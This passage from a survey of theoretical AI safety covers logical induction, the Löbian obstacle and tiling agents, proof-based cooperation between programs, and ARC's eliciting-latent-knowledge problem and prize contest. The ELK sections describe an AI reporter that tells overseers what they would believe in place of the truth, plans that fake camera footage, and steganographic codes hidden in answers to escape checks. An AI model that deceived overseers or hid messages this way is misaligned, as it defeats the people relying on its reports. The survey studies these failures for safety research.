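Logical induction can handle self-referential sentences. For a series of sentences of the form "my price on day n is below 0.80", the price approaches 0.80 so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. The earlier reasoner with a symbol for its own probabilities treated the liar sentence in much the same way, but no program could compute its probabilities. The paper also proves that a logical inductor trusts its own later probabilities in a certain sense, which bears directly on the Löbian obstacle.

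### Guarantees about the long run only

All these theorems describe what happens eventually. If someone set every price in a logical inductor to 0 on day 23, it would still be a logical inductor, because traders can make only a finite profit in one day. The same is true for any finite number of days. Strictly speaking, the criterion therefore doesn't constrain the prices on any day within anyone's lifetime.

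For any logical inductor, no program can take a provable sentence and a margin of error and return a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of 1. Such a program would let us decide which sentences are provable, which is impossible for a theory that includes arithmetic. We could search for a proof of a sentence while watching its price. If the sentence is provable, the search succeeds. If it is not, its price approaches a value below 1, so with a small enough margin we would eventually see the price outside that margin after the day the program gave.

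This does not rule out useful guarantees for narrower classes of sentences, but the paper gives none. It also gives no definite figure for its algorithm's running time, which depends on the order in which the program lists traders and tries prices. The search is far too slow to use in practice. To check one set of prices for 50 unrelated sentences, the algorithm may have to consider 2⁵⁰ combinations of true and false, more than a quadrillion. Limiting the traders to faster programs would reduce the computation the inductor needs, but the inductor would miss more patterns.

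Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compared it to Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out, though its basic idea of rewarding accurate and simple predictors is common in machine learning. They suggested trying a small set of fast traders in a limited field, and left open whether this would work.

A trader could exploit even an inductor's final, limiting prices if someone posted them from the first day. It would choose a series of symbols that the axioms do not constrain and build a longer and longer statement about them, always adding whichever outcome the prices make less likely. The statement's price at least halves with each addition, so buying one share at every stage costs no more than $1 in total. A world in which all these statements are true always remains plausible, and in that world the trader's gains are unlimited. A genuine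 inductor avoids this because its prices are still changing and can respond to the pattern.

### No account of what to do

A logical inductor has no mechanism for selecting which questions to work on. It goes through its traders in order and prices whatever they trade, so someone who cares only about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, cannot make it focus on that question. An agent with limited time has to do better, because deciding which calculation is worth making is often most of the problem.

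A further difficulty arises when an agent that is itself a known program chooses an action. It may consider what would happen if it did something that it will not in fact do, but its program determines what it will do, so the supposition is mathematically false. People can reason well from some suppositions like this. In 1993, a mathematician could have given a sensible answer about what would follow for elliptic curves if Fermat's last theorem were false. But once a theorem is proved, any statement follows from its negation in standard logic.

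A logical inductor might give sensible answers conditional on a false statement while it still assigns that statement a non-negligible probability, before the disproof arrives, but no theorem guarantees this. As the statement's probability approaches 0, probabilities conditional on it become unreliable. This is a serious gap for research that began with an agent deciding whether to build its successor.

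### Precedents and later work

Most of the ideas behind logical induction were old. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended probability theory with Dutch-book arguments in the 1930s. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 asked for a weaker version that would suit reasoners who do not know every logical consequence of their beliefs. In 2012, Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock used a betting market as a learning algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues credit all of these, and describe their own work as extending the betting-market algorithm to every sentence of a formal language.

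Their survey of related work leaves out perhaps the closest precedent, a method called defensive forecasting that Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer described in 2005. A forecaster announces a probability for each event in turn, and a gambler bets against it using a strategy the forecaster knows in advance. They proved that if the gambler's strategy is continuous, the forecaster can always choose probabilities that keep the gambler from getting richer. With one event at a time, the reason is the same as for the smooth trader above. A gambler who buys at some prices and sells at others must do neither at some price in between.

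This makes the price-setting step much less original than it looks, since a key tool had been available for more than ten years. The 2005 method does not supply the rest of the result, because its forecaster learns what happened before making the next forecast. A logical inductor may get an answer only after an almost indefinite delay, or never, and meanwhile its sentences are connected in ways it has not yet discovered. The criterion deals with this by valuing a trader's shares across all plausible worlds. Otherwise, nobody could make money from inconsistent prices on sentences that never pay out, and there would be no reason for those prices to be coherent.

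*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation, uses the same criterion and still calls it a partial solution. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey written to recruit mathematicians, still states the definition in essentially the same form and suggests using it in games between programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma only if it can prove that the other player will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other. PA can verify that if it proves they both cooperate, they will find the proof and do so, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves that they cooperate.

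But a FairBot with limited time either finds its proof or gets no information from the search. Levine proposes that, while the search is still running, a logical inductor could supply a probability that the other player will cooperate. The proposal applies the 2016 theory without extending it, and an agent would still need a rule for turning that probability into a choice. In separate work on how much any such method could achieve, *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) presents results on the limits of inductive logics that a computer can carry out.

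### Why one definition was enough

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They set out to give their algorithm only two of them, that a computer can run it and that no efficient trader can exploit it, and ten more turned out to follow from those two.

This worked because most of the ten have the same form. Each of these says that the probabilities should respect some pattern, and any efficient program that can spot a violation can also bet against it. Every such requirement therefore corresponds to a trader, and the list already contains every efficient trader. Traders can also be much simpler than the hypotheses in Solomonoff induction. Each hypothesis has to predict everything the reasoner will observe, whereas a trader may only check that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. The algorithm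 combines these small corrections, and nobody has to work out in advance which ones matter.

Most of the properties it lacks do not have this form. No trader can profit from a reasoner being slow or thinking about the wrong question. The reasoner is also not guaranteed to become certain of a general law after seeing that every instance holds. A trader who bought unlimited shares in an unprovable law would face unlimited possible losses, since a world in which the law is false always remains plausible. A better definition could not have fixed this, because no computable method can guarantee such certainty and also be coherent in the limit.

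The case of logical induction supports looking for a single failure behind a list of separate demands. The list helped because it was long and precise enough to check the answer against. The case also supports reading more widely, since statisticians had already published much of the method. The original demand was for a principled account of how to reason about claims before they are proved. Logical induction meets a weaker version of that demand, because its account applies only to a reasoner that has no deadline and makes no decisions.

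## What became of the Löbian obstacle

An agent that acts only on proofs cannot approve a successor that reasons as it does, because it would first have to believe that everything the successor proves is true. A logical inductor can rely on its own future reasoning with a weaker belief. It expects its later probabilities to be accurate on average, which Löb's theorem does not rule out.

### Trust on average

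Garrabrant and colleagues proved several results about what a logical inductor expects its future probabilities to be. One is that, over time, its current probability for a sentence approaches the probability it expects to have later, so it will not keep giving a low probability to claims that it expects to find likely tomorrow.

The self-trust theorem goes further. Take any sequence of sentences φₙ that a fast program can list, and a threshold p such as 0.95. Then, as n grows,

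**Eₙ[φₙ × I(P₍later₎(φₙ) > p)] ≳ p × Eₙ[I(P₍later₎(φₙ) > p)].**

Eₙ is the expected value according to the inductor's beliefs on day n, and φₙ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. I is 0 when the later probability is at or below p, rises steadily to 1 just above p, and then stays there. The sign ≳ means "at least as large as, apart from an error that shrinks to zero". If the expectation on the right isn't vanishingly small, dividing both sides by it shows that the probability of φₙ today, on the supposition that its later probability will be above p, is at least about p. For example, an inductor may give a claim a low probability now and still give it at least about 95 per cent on the supposition that its later probability will be above 95 per cent.

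The switch has to be gradual because of sentences like "my later probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false. On that assumption, an inductor should give the sentence a probability near 0, so the theorem would be false with a sudden switch. With the gradual switch, the inductor can trust its later beliefs in general and still expect to do better than its later self on paradoxical sentences like this one.

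Löb's theorem starts from "if X is provable, then X is true", which a single exception would refute. The self-trust theorem allows exceptions, since up to 5 per cent of the claims that pass a 95 per cent threshold may be false. The proof of Löb's theorem also breaks down. It uses a sentence that means "if this sentence is provable, then X", and the nearest counterpart for probabilities is "if my probability for this sentence is above p, then X". When X is known to be false, this means that the probability is not above p, which is a version of the liar sentence. A logical inductor gives that sentence a probability close to p. Because it never becomes certain of the sentence, the later steps of the proof can't make it certain of X.

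Logical inductors also avoid the sequence of ever weaker theories. A logical inductor that starts from PA can learn from experience to trust the much stronger theory ZFC, in the limited sense that it assigns probability close to 1 to there being no proof of a contradiction up to any length it can compute. It also learns to distrust inconsistent theories long before anyone could find the contradiction, provided a fast program can list those theories. Its trust in ZFC is therefore more than a default it gives every theory until someone finds a contradiction.

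The theorem does not yet give us an agent that can safely build successors. It concerns a reasoner's own later beliefs, but a successor may be a different program with different evidence. It covers only claims that a fast program can list, which may not include claims about what a smarter successor will do. It also does not specify how to choose an action.

Sam Eisenstat extended the theory to agents that make choices, though Demski calls the result limited in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024). The agent picks one of two actions each turn, using a logical inductor to estimate which is better. Under certain assumptions, it comes to expect that its choices over the next k turns will do at least as well as any rival program's. But k must be fixed, and the rival must be a fast program that ignores the inductor's probabilities, so that the agent can work out in advance everything the rival would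 do. The result therefore doesn't cover a successor whose actions its parent cannot predict, which is the case that made the problem hard.

### Programs that cooperate because of Löb's theorem

Meanwhile, researchers had found that Löb's theorem lets programs cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma if they can read each other's source code. In the 1980s, R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No opponent can exploit it, but two such programs defect against each other if their code differs in any way.

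Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a more flexible program, the FairBot described earlier, which here searches for its proofs in PA. It is not obvious that two FairBots should cooperate, since it seems equally possible that neither finds its proof. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that they do. Let A be "the first cooperates" and B be "the second cooperates". PA proves each of these lines:

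1. □A → B and □B → A, by the definition of FairBot.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), by combining the two parts of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both is a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Line 4 has the form "if this is provable, then it is true", which is what caused the proof-based parent's problem. The parent needed that to hold for every claim its successor might prove, and Löb's theorem then made every claim provable, including the harmful ones. The FairBots need it for only one claim, that they both cooperate. Their code makes line 4 true, and the conclusion is good for both players.

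Two FairBots can cooperate in this way even if they use different programming languages and different axioms. For example, one that searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one that assumes PA is consistent.

FairBot's main fault is that it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which adds a second condition: it must also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PA is too weak to prove this about FairBot, which defects against that program because there is no proof that the program will cooperate. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent, so PrudentBot uses PA with that assumption added for this proof. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against the program that always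 cooperates.

A real program has to stop searching at some point. Suppose each FairBot reads every possible proof of up to k characters and defects if none of them works. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem that applies to such bounded searches. Suppose a theory proves, for every large enough k, that a claim about k is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then the theory proves the claim for every k beyond some point, provided f(k) grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k. For large k, this gives a proof of cooperation short enough for both FairBots to find, roughly because the proof only has to mention the searches, and writing down the number k takes about log k characters. Tracing the searches step by step would make the proof far longer than k.

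Researchers outside this field now use the argument. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses it to show that neither of two FairBots would gain by switching to another program.

### A shorter route

In 2023 Critch published a simpler argument based on a lemma by James Payor. It says that

**if a theory proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x.**

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), Critch takes x to mean "everyone in the group cooperates". Call the group trustworthy if it cooperates whenever someone can prove that it will, so that □x → x. The lemma's assumption is then that the group cooperates if it can prove that it is trustworthy. The proof goes as follows:

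1. x → (□x → x), because if x is true, anything implies it.
2. □x → □(□x → x), by putting a box around line 1 and distributing it.
3. □x → x, from line 2 and the assumption. The group is trustworthy.
4. □(□x → x), because the theory has just proved line 3. The group is provably trustworthy.
5. x, from line 4 and the assumption. The group cooperates.

The approach in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* doesn't need the self-referring sentence in Löb's proof, or the fact that a theory can check its own proofs. The paper describes it as about three times as efficient as using Löb's theorem, measured by the length and complexity of the proofs.

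Because the lemma assumes so little, researchers hope that a version of it holds for probabilities, so that agents who are confident in each other, but have no proof, could cooperate in the same way. One difficulty is that uncertainty can accumulate over a chain of inferences, which does not happen with proofs. If "A implies B" and A each have a probability of 0.9, B may have a probability of only 0.8. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* was an attempt at such a version, but its author now stands by only some of the core intuitions. *Payor's Lemma*, a reference page last edited in May 2026, still describes the probabilistic version as a possibility.

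### Chocolate and successors

Slepnev's 2017 *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* applied the idea to the original problem in a toy model. Someone asks a program, X, either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, Y, as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. X can find out whether PA proves any given sentence.

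X could win by refusing all successors or by accepting only exact copies of itself, but then it could never improve. If it accepted Y whenever PA proves that Y is a winner, it would reject itself, for the reason Gödel gave. By analogy with FairBot, it might instead accept Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner".

But this rule accepts every program. Suppose X accepts Y. If Y is a loser, X is a loser for having accepted it, so "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner" is true because its first half is false. If Y is a winner, the sentence is also true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves the sentence, whatever Y is, and X accepts Y.

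Slepnev's solution was to count steps. A program loses in one step if it says no to chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that says no, and so on. X accepts Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. Accepting a bad program no longer makes the test true. If Y says no to chocolate and X accepts it, Y loses in one step and X in two, so Y fails the test. X accepts itself, since it obviously can't lose in fewer steps than it does. X is also a winner if what PA proves is true. It says yes to chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. No successor it accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two, and the same reasoning rules out every larger number of steps.

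The rule works because X only has to check that its successor is no worse than itself, without establishing that its own reasoning is sound. This is a weaker and more natural requirement than a proof of safety, and the counting serves the same purpose as the unknown number κ in the 2013 repair. But Slepnev assumed that X could instantly determine whether PA proves a statement, and the goal is again to prevent something from ever happening.

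### Why the work paused and who resumed it

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the 2013 draft, left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself, according to its abstract. Logical induction provided better tools for that question in 2016, but MIRI soon put much of its effort elsewhere. In November 2018 it announced that it had started new lines of research alongside agent foundations and would keep most of its results private by default. In December 2020 it reported that the newer lines had largely failed and that it was looking for other plans. In 2024 MIRI turned to policy, and its theory team came to an end.

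Abram Demski tried to restart work on tiling in late 2024. In *Seeking Collaborators* he wrote that he knew of no one else who had worked on it and still did. He thought this was partly because others expected powerful AI to arrive before such theoretical results could be useful. He was not being paid for the project. He still considered it perhaps the best-motivated approach in theoretical AI safety, because the question of when one mind can trust another includes when people can trust an AI and when an AI would let people correct it.

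In their 2025 paper, Demski and colleagues defined trust in terms of preference instead of proof, so that one agent trusts another if it would prefer not to modify the other when given the chance. They applied this to updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation. Suppose someone who can predict an agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, they ask the agent for $10, and on tails, they give it $100, but only if it would have paid on heads. Agreeing to pay is worth $45 on average, but once the coin has landed heads, an ordinary agent refuses because paying would only lose it $10. Before the toss, an ordinary agent would therefore want to rewrite itself to pay, while an updateless agent has no reason to rewrite itself because it would pay anyway.

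In one version of the theory, the agent chooses an entire policy at once, specifying its response to every possible observation. It is easy to show that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its design affects outcomes only through its actions. But the agent has already decided everything its later self will do, so it does not have to trust that later self.

The more interesting theorem is about an agent that makes each choice separately and does not know its other choices in advance. It knows only that it will make them by the same rule. Demski and colleagues proved that this agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself either, but they needed strong assumptions:

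- Each modification changes only one other choice.
- The agent's separate choices never work against each other. Suppose it gets $10 for pressing a green button twice, $5 for pressing a red one twice, and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red.
- The agent expects at least as much from "whatever I turn out to choose" as from the best option it could name. If its options are worth 6 and 10, it must value its unknown choice at 10 or more.

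They admit that the last assumption is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. This comes close to requiring the foresight that the Vingean principle rules out. They hoped to use logical induction to replace the assumption with a more realistic one, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, which makes them a poor basis for commitments. Earlier, Demski and Martín Soto had worked out a version of updateless decision theory for logical inductors, but they did not prove a tiling theorem.

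The 2025 theorem treats self-modification as a special kind of action that always works. In a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, Demski instead gave every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. In *Understanding Trust project update* (2026), he called this an incremental improvement and said that most of his hope for the coming year came from Eisenstat's work on how concepts form.

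*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned manuscript that cites the follow-up paper, weakens the assumption about unknown choices. If the agent undervalues its unknown choice by at most ε, its preference for modifying itself is also at most ε, so the proof does not amplify the error. As the agent learns, the average error shrinks towards zero. But the result still requires either restrictions on how the agent's choices interact, or an agent that keeps trying every relevant combination of actions for ever, though less and less often. The second option is hard to accept for a safety property, because some actions can do irreversible harm the first time they are tried. The parent and successor also still share a single logical inductor, and the manuscript leaves open what happens if the successor has its own.

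Demski is working on a version of that last question. *Abram Demski*, a page about his projects for the research training programme MATS, describes one inductor that stands for human scientific and philosophical progress and another that stands for AI progress. The question is when the first should trust the second.

### Whether the problem is avoidable

A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* suggested that we might not need to solve the problem. Developers could keep part of the system fixed, such as the algorithm that trains it, and let everything else become very capable. Present-day deep learning already works roughly this way. Proving something about a fixed learning algorithm might be easier than proving it about a system that can rewrite every part of itself.

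Demski replied that if we do not know what algorithm a trained system is running, we cannot rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. He also doubted that we could rely on what the system would eventually converge to, because any interesting system takes too long to converge. The commenter answered that good enough guarantees about the system would also keep such agents contained. That is true, but nobody has such guarantees, and getting them may be as hard as the problem they would replace.

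A fixed part can also block improvements. In Fallenstein and Kumar's operating-system example, the simple safeguard prevented any update from improving the proof checker. Developers who use AI systems to design better training algorithms would have to give up either the fixed part or the improvement. The suggestion is therefore a good way to gain time, and it may be enough for systems that don't redesign themselves.

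In the same exchange, Demski conceded that he had lost interest in the proof-based approach, because results about probabilities seemed strong enough and the probabilistic solutions looked less suspicious. He still expected Löb-like reasoning to matter for cooperation, and hoped to use Payor's lemma there.

### A different standard of trust

The Löbian obstacle was weakened for agents that rely on proofs, then replaced by a different question for agents that rely on expectations. Most of the progress came from this change of standard. Löb's theorem does not prevent an agent from trusting its successor if the agent only has to expect the successor to do well. The difficulty is then how the agent should value choices it cannot foresee. The new standard is also weaker where it matters most, since a successor that is right on average can still make one catastrophic mistake.

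The pause seems to have had more to do with strategy than with mathematical difficulty. Stuart Armstrong made his point about probabilities in 2013, and both versions of updateless decision theory existed by 2010. Yet Demski and colleagues knew of no published tiling theorem for the theory before their own, and their simplest one can be proved in a few lines. MIRI's secrecy may explain some of the gap, and Demski mentions many unpublished results. Mathematical difficulty explains more of what is still missing, because attempts to drop the unrealistic assumptions have so far introduced others.

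This history supports asking early whether a requirement is stronger than its purpose needs. It also supports studying the theorem behind an obstacle for its own sake, since Löb's theorem turned out to help cooperation more than it had hindered trust. It counts against treating a long period without published progress as evidence that a problem is too hard.

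## Eliciting latent knowledge: proposals and counterexamples, 2021 to 2022

An agent that builds a smarter successor has to rely on reasoning it cannot follow, and so do people who let an AI system act for them. Christiano and colleagues addressed the second case in their December 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). They assumed that the system already understood what its plans would do, so the problem was getting it to tell people.

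### The diamond in the vault

Their example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with many sensors and mechanical devices. No human can operate all the devices, so an AI does. The AI contains a predictor, a network that predicts the video the camera will record next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate these videos by whether the diamond looks safe. The AI searches many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted video looks good.

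Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One plan might stop a thief in a way nobody had thought of. Another might let the thief swap the diamond for a fake, or make the camera show an old picture. The raters see only the video, and the diamond looks safe in both cases, so the search does not favour the plan that protects it.

Yet the predictor correctly predicted what the camera would show after the camera stopped showing the room, which it could hardly do unless the tampering appeared somewhere in its calculations. ARC therefore proposed adding a second output to the network, called the reporter, which uses the same calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" With an honest reporter, people could reject a bad plan without understanding how the plan works.

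The reporter is hard to train because people can grade its answers only when they know the right ones. The obvious method is to train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and humans can see everything that happens, and hope it stays honest in hard cases.

### Two reporters with the same score

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues supposed that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend on which, with probabilities for each dependence. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

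A direct translator finds the points where the predictor places the diamond and works out which of the human's options they match. A human simulator ignores those points and computes what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video alone.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label it correctly? |
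|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

Training can use only cases like the first two rows, where both reporters give the same answers. If people label 10,000 questions correctly, both reporters will answer all of them correctly. They then have the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, so the loss gives no reason to expect training to produce one rather than the other.

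If a trick fools the labellers into giving one wrong answer, training counts the direct translator's true answer as an error, while the human simulator copies the mistake and keeps its perfect score. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains that the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits all the labels, but "say what the questioner thinks is true" still does.

Yudkowsky had focused on such errors in discussing a similar problem. Christiano and colleagues set them aside because the two reporters would score equally well even with perfect labels. A method that favoured the translator would probably still work despite a few errors. Labellers could also make errors rarer, for instance by having a second AI point out how they might be mistaken and skipping any question that left them unsure.

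### The builder and the breaker

ARC did its research as a game between a builder, who wants a method that works, and a breaker, who looks for a way it could fail. One researcher can play both sides. A round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a possible situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that situation.
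4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead.
5. The builder can object that the situation is impossible, or that training would find the good reporter after all.

The breaker needs another situation if the objection succeeds, and the builder needs another strategy if it fails. In the first round, the builder proposed training on easy questions. The breaker defeated this strategy using the two Bayes nets as the situation and the human simulator as the bad reporter.

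The breaker only has to show that a failure is possible, not that it is likely. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, posted soon after the report, claims no more than that about the failures it describes, and it puts the burden of proof on the builder.

The breaker's story counts only if it describes a reporter that understands a plain question and gives a clearly wrong answer, although the predictor's calculations contain the right one. ARC had no general definition of what a network "knows", and argued that it did not need one yet because every strategy so far had failed in cases nobody would dispute, such as a thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake. A thief replacing the diamond's atoms one by one over many years would be a disputable case. The breaker also cannot use an arbitrary reporter, such as one that answers honestly except in 2022, when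 it says "banana", since ordinary training methods would probably avoid producing it.

The builder must propose an honest system that performs about as well as the original and takes only a little more computation to train. Otherwise developers would be tempted to use the dishonest one.

### Better labels

The builder next proposed having a human operate the vault, try to fool the humans watching, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

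The breaker answered with a better simulator, which still reasons in human terms but checks all hundred weaknesses. It catches every trick that the operator can devise and the predictor recognises, so the translator has no advantage in training. The simulator would still miss an attack that exploits something no human understands, such as an obscure effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory.

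People could learn about that effect if they had AI assistants to do experiments and explain the results. ARC assumed for the sake of argument that such assistants would be honest, and that methods for training them, such as debate between AIs, would work. The breaker objected that gradient descent, which trains a network through many small adjustments, may find useful patterns with much less computation than anyone would need to discover and explain them. For example, a network might predict how proteins fold long before developers have enough computing power to train one that also explains why. When the available computation runs out, the predictor may still use patterns that people do not understand. A reporter that simulates the best-informed humans would then pass every test they can set and still miss tampering that depends on those patterns.

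The last attempt to improve the labels was imitative generalization, which does not use explanations. The method searches for the change to the humans' own model of the world that would most improve their predictions, and the humans adopt that change. The breaker pointed out that the best model might contain nothing recognisable as a diamond or a robber. People could use it to predict the video, but not to say whether the diamond was there. ARC compared this to aliens giving people a program that simulates the people's own universe. The people would have all the rules but would still have to work out which parts of the program represented them.

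### Penalties for the wrong reporter

If the answers could not separate the two reporters, something about how they worked might. The builder therefore tried adding penalties to the loss.

A penalty on complexity favours a translator over a human simulator only if the translator is simpler. It may be, because it only has to locate the relevant information in the predictor, while the simulator has to contain a model of how people reason. But the translator can grow with the predictor, whereas the simulator's size depends only on the humans. If the predictor describes the world particle by particle, even "How many people are in the room?" may need a translation so long that the penalty favours the simulator.

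A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness. It is meant to favor the translator, which can reuse the predictor's work, over the simulator, which has to reason about the video from scratch. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables and an answer depends on a large share of them, reading off the answer may take longer than imitating a person. The builder could look for questions that require hard reasoning the predictor has already done. Encrypted messages would not help, because neither reporter could decode them. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that suitable questions exist, and left this as a direction for research.

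The builder also tried penalising reporters for using the later parts of the predictor's computation. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen later rips. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed it. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip, because that determines what people will believe.

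The breaker reversed the order of events. A thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can notice. Once the camera has been tampered with, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether it will be. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds that either the diamond is safe or people will think so. It then gets a smaller penalty than an honest reporter because it finishes sooner.

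The builder could also penalise reporters that work with many different predictors, because a human simulator needs only the video and would work with almost any of them. A similar test could expose a fake interpreter. In Astral Codex Ten's example, someone who claims to translate Chinese is secretly given a recording in Klingon. An honest interpreter will be lost, but a fake will carry on as before. The breaker responds with a reporter that stores a description of its own predictor and outputs nonsense when attached to any other. The description takes up little storage if the predictor is simple to specify, like a vast simulation that runs on a few physical laws.

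The breaker had less success against a penalty for inconsistent answers across many situations. A simulator might report tampering in one case and deny it in a nearly identical case where the evidence was out of view. ARC suspected that a bad reporter could easily learn to look consistent, but admitted that its argument was far from conclusive.

### Ontology identification

Most of these counterexamples assume that direct translation is harder than simulating a human. ARC worked through a precise example using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The humans in it see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They explain the counts in terms of objects, such as one that flickers and one that moves diagonally, while the predictor tracks every cell.

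Each object is a pattern of cells, so a direct translator has to store the patterns and search for them. The translator's size and running time grow in proportion to the number of cells in the objects. ARC assumed that the humans' rules for how objects behave, and the time needed to apply them, would grow more slowly. Under that assumption, the simulator is simpler and faster than the direct translator when the objects are large enough.

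ARC called the task of matching the parts of an unfamiliar model to the things people care about "ontology identification". An ontology is the set of things someone uses to describe the world. MIRI had studied the problem for years. One example is Soares's diamond-making program, which must still recognise carbon after learning that atoms have parts. ARC did not know whether ontology identification made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining ELK problem. Much of the rest concerned predictors that run their own learning or planning processes, since each process might have knowledge to elicit.

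The Game of Life example makes the assumption about computation believable, but it is less clear that all of the breaker's assumptions can hold at once. The predictor has to be enormous but have a shorter description than the human's model. Yet a good predictor must include what it knows about human psychology, which takes a long description. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would save the builder's proposal but said the question was not completely settled. Under the rules, the builder had to prove that the combination was impossible.

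### The contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited anyone to play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy submitted by 15 February. A proposal could win without solving the problem if it survived every published counterexample, so that the breaker would need a new one. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, the contest existed mostly to find researchers for ARC to hire. ARC then consisted of Christiano and Xu.

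ARC also paid four people for ideas they had already put forward. Some of these would have an AI design experiments to expose tampering that people had missed. One problem is that an experiment might do the tampering itself and so create false evidence. The builder could reply that exposing old tampering should take fewer steps than faking it from scratch. In the breaker's example, tampering that takes an AI 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to undo. People can expose 200 steps of tampering in 10 steps. But exposing 2,100 steps of tampering takes 200, while someone could fake the evidence in an untouched vault in little more than 100, so the most thoroughly corrupted vaults would look the safest.

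The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covered 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000. By the end of the contest, there were 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, totalling $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 that ARC had offered for a new idea that was promising enough or that required another new idea to break.

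### Useful answers and hidden messages

The largest group of winners started from the fact that a direct translator's answers contain information that is not in the video. If one vault still has its diamond and another has only a convincing picture, only the translator gives different answers for the two. Rewarding varied answers alone would not work, because a simulator could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and pick one of the stories a person would find believable after seeing the video.

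These entrants proposed rewarding the reporter for useful answers instead. A second AI with limited computing power uses the reporter's answers to perform a task, most often guessing the predictor's internal state. True facts about the world should help it more than random stories.

The first counterexample was steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. A reporter could say "the diamond is on the pedestal" or "on the pedestal is the diamond", and its choice of wording would carry one bit of information. It could also make up answers to questions that people cannot check, and twenty such yes-or-no answers can carry any of more than a million messages. The second AI learns from the reporter's answers, so it can learn facts from them, but it can also learn to read a code.

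Many entrants anticipated this, so they restricted the reporter to a few fixed answers and required its answers to be consistent with each other. The reporter then has to hide its message in a complete story that a person would accept, and finding a suitable story may take too much computation.

The breaker therefore looked for parts of the story that the reporter could change freely. Events on the far side of the moon don't affect a diamond in a vault, so any answer about them fits the story. The builder can ban irrelevant questions, but the reporter can also change its answers to some relevant ones. Once people think tampering is possible, they can no longer tell from the video what happened in the room, or even whether there was any tampering. The reporter could then use its answer to "Did anyone tamper with the camera?" as another part of its code.

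The Alignment Research Center considered this a substantial extra assumption and gave prizes to proposals that failed only at this stage. It gave honourable mentions to proposals that simple codes could defeat.

### A screen too fast for the camera

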